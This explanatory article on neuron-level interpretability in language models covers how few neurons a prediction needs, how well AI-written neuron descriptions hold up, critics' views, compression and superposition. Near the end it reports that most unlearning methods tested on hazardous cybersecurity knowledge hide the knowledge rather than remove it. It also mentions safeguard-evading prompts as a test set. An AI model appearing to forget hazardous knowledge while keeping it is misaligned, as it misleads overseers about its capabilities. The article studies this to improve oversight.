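### How many neurons a prediction needs

A model would still be hard to read if every prediction depended on most of its neurons. Tigges and colleagues tested this by setting the weakest activations to zero. In each layer, the model they studied processes each token with experts that have 4,096 neurons in total, not counting a shared expert that is always on. Keeping only the 320 strongest of these neurons increased loss by 2.9%.

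The paper calls this effect modest, but small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in size. Under the scaling formula of Busbridge and colleagues, a dense model with about 4.9 billion parameters has a 2.9% higher loss than one with 8 billion when both are trained on 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is approximate because the formula does not cover mixture-of-experts models.

The count of 320 also excludes the shared expert, which the researchers did not change. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

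The larger contribution of inneratom-ai was to extend the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, they found how many neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
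|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for a single token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model still needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, nobody could read an explanation that long. A person could follow only the part that matters for one question, such as the choice between "is" and "are".

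This evidence doesn't fully support the post's title, because a model could use many neurons that are each easy to describe. The rising number is better evidence of how large models use their size. If they only stored more rarely needed facts, there would be little reason for an average prediction to use 20 times as many neurons. The increase suggests that larger models apply more features to ordinary text, which fits the many-features account. It is not conclusive, because larger models might also spread the same features over more neurons.

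Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens. If an expert receives mostly cooking terms, its neurons can respond to little else. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may be different.

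### How good are the descriptions?

A description of a neuron should predict when the neuron will be active. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then gave the descriptions to another language model, which could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

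Random text makes the first test fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "animals" would separate passages about dogs from most other text. A 5% error rate also matters more when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and its description misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In a million passages, the description would match 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron, but also 49,950 that don't.

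In a harder test, the researchers turned a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The description therefore captures most of what the neuron does when strongly active, but misses a substantial part.

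The results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so testing on ordinary text is not enough. The post suggests trying nonsense text, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and puzzles with new rules the model must learn from the prompt. The agents partly addressed this concern by writing text that strongly activated the neurons, which shows that the descriptions work beyond the texts they were based on. It does not show whether the same neurons have other functions in the situations the post lists.

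Other researchers criticised Cammarata's essay soon after it appeared. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of "Finding Neurons in a Haystack", called the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. November's technical papers provided measurements that the essay lacked, which weakens the charge that it is a hunch.

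*Media Monitor* also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Knowing that a group of neurons represents Texas does not explain how the model's weights get from Texas to Austin. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe very few of the individual weights in ordinary models. Cammarata also accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

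Incomplete descriptions of neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that need training.

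### Would readable neurons make a network smaller?

If a sentence could replace a neuron, language models would be extremely compressible. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, with 4,096 each for the gate, the up value and the list of numbers it adds to the memory. A 20-word description, chosen from a vocabulary of 65,000 words, contains at most 320 bits. Two descriptions for each of the 459,000 neurons, one per pole, would take up about 37 megabytes, which is about 300 times smaller than the 11 gigabytes the neurons' weights take up at 16 bits per weight.

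However, nobody has shown that a language model could be rebuilt this way. The 73% figure is for strong activations of one neuron at a time, and errors would probably build up if every neuron were replaced at once. The language model that predicts the activations already contains information about Colorado, so its size would have to be counted too. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a neuron's weights could store about 25,000 bits, nearly 40 times as many as its two descriptions. The extra bits may include exactly how strongly the neuron responds to thousands of words, which a label such as "Colorado" leaves out.

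Setting weak activations to zero does not make the model smaller either, because different tokens use different neurons. If each token used a random 7.8% of the neurons, 50 tokens would together use about 98% of them. Real tokens do not use neurons at random, but a neuron idle for most text may still be essential for a rare topic. The method could reduce computation if the model could predict with little computation which neurons it will need, as a router does for experts, but all the parameters would still have to be stored.

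Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons, so readable neurons don't necessarily make it easier to remove unwanted knowledge. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. The same neuron can also be involved in several facts, so deleting the neuron for "John" to remove knowledge of the password tool John the Ripper could also damage what the model knows about the Gospel of John. This sharing limits how cleanly a topic can be removed, even without superposition.

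In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore stop using information without freeing the space that stores it.

Even if neurons are free of superposition, the shared memory between the layers may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination in well-trained networks that are close to full capacity. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the savings. The shared memory needs compression more because every layer writes to the same few thousand dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, 459,000 neurons add their contributions to a list of only 4,096 numbers. Even with readable neurons,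 the shared memory would still need compression, so the interference that Liu and colleagues measured at the output layer could still limit how narrow a model can be.

Cammarata's result on size does suggest one way to shrink a network, by merging neurons that respond to related things, such as different kinds of car. Descriptions of the neurons could help to choose which ones to merge. The smaller network would lose some distinctions, but someone who only needs to count vehicles may not care about their make.
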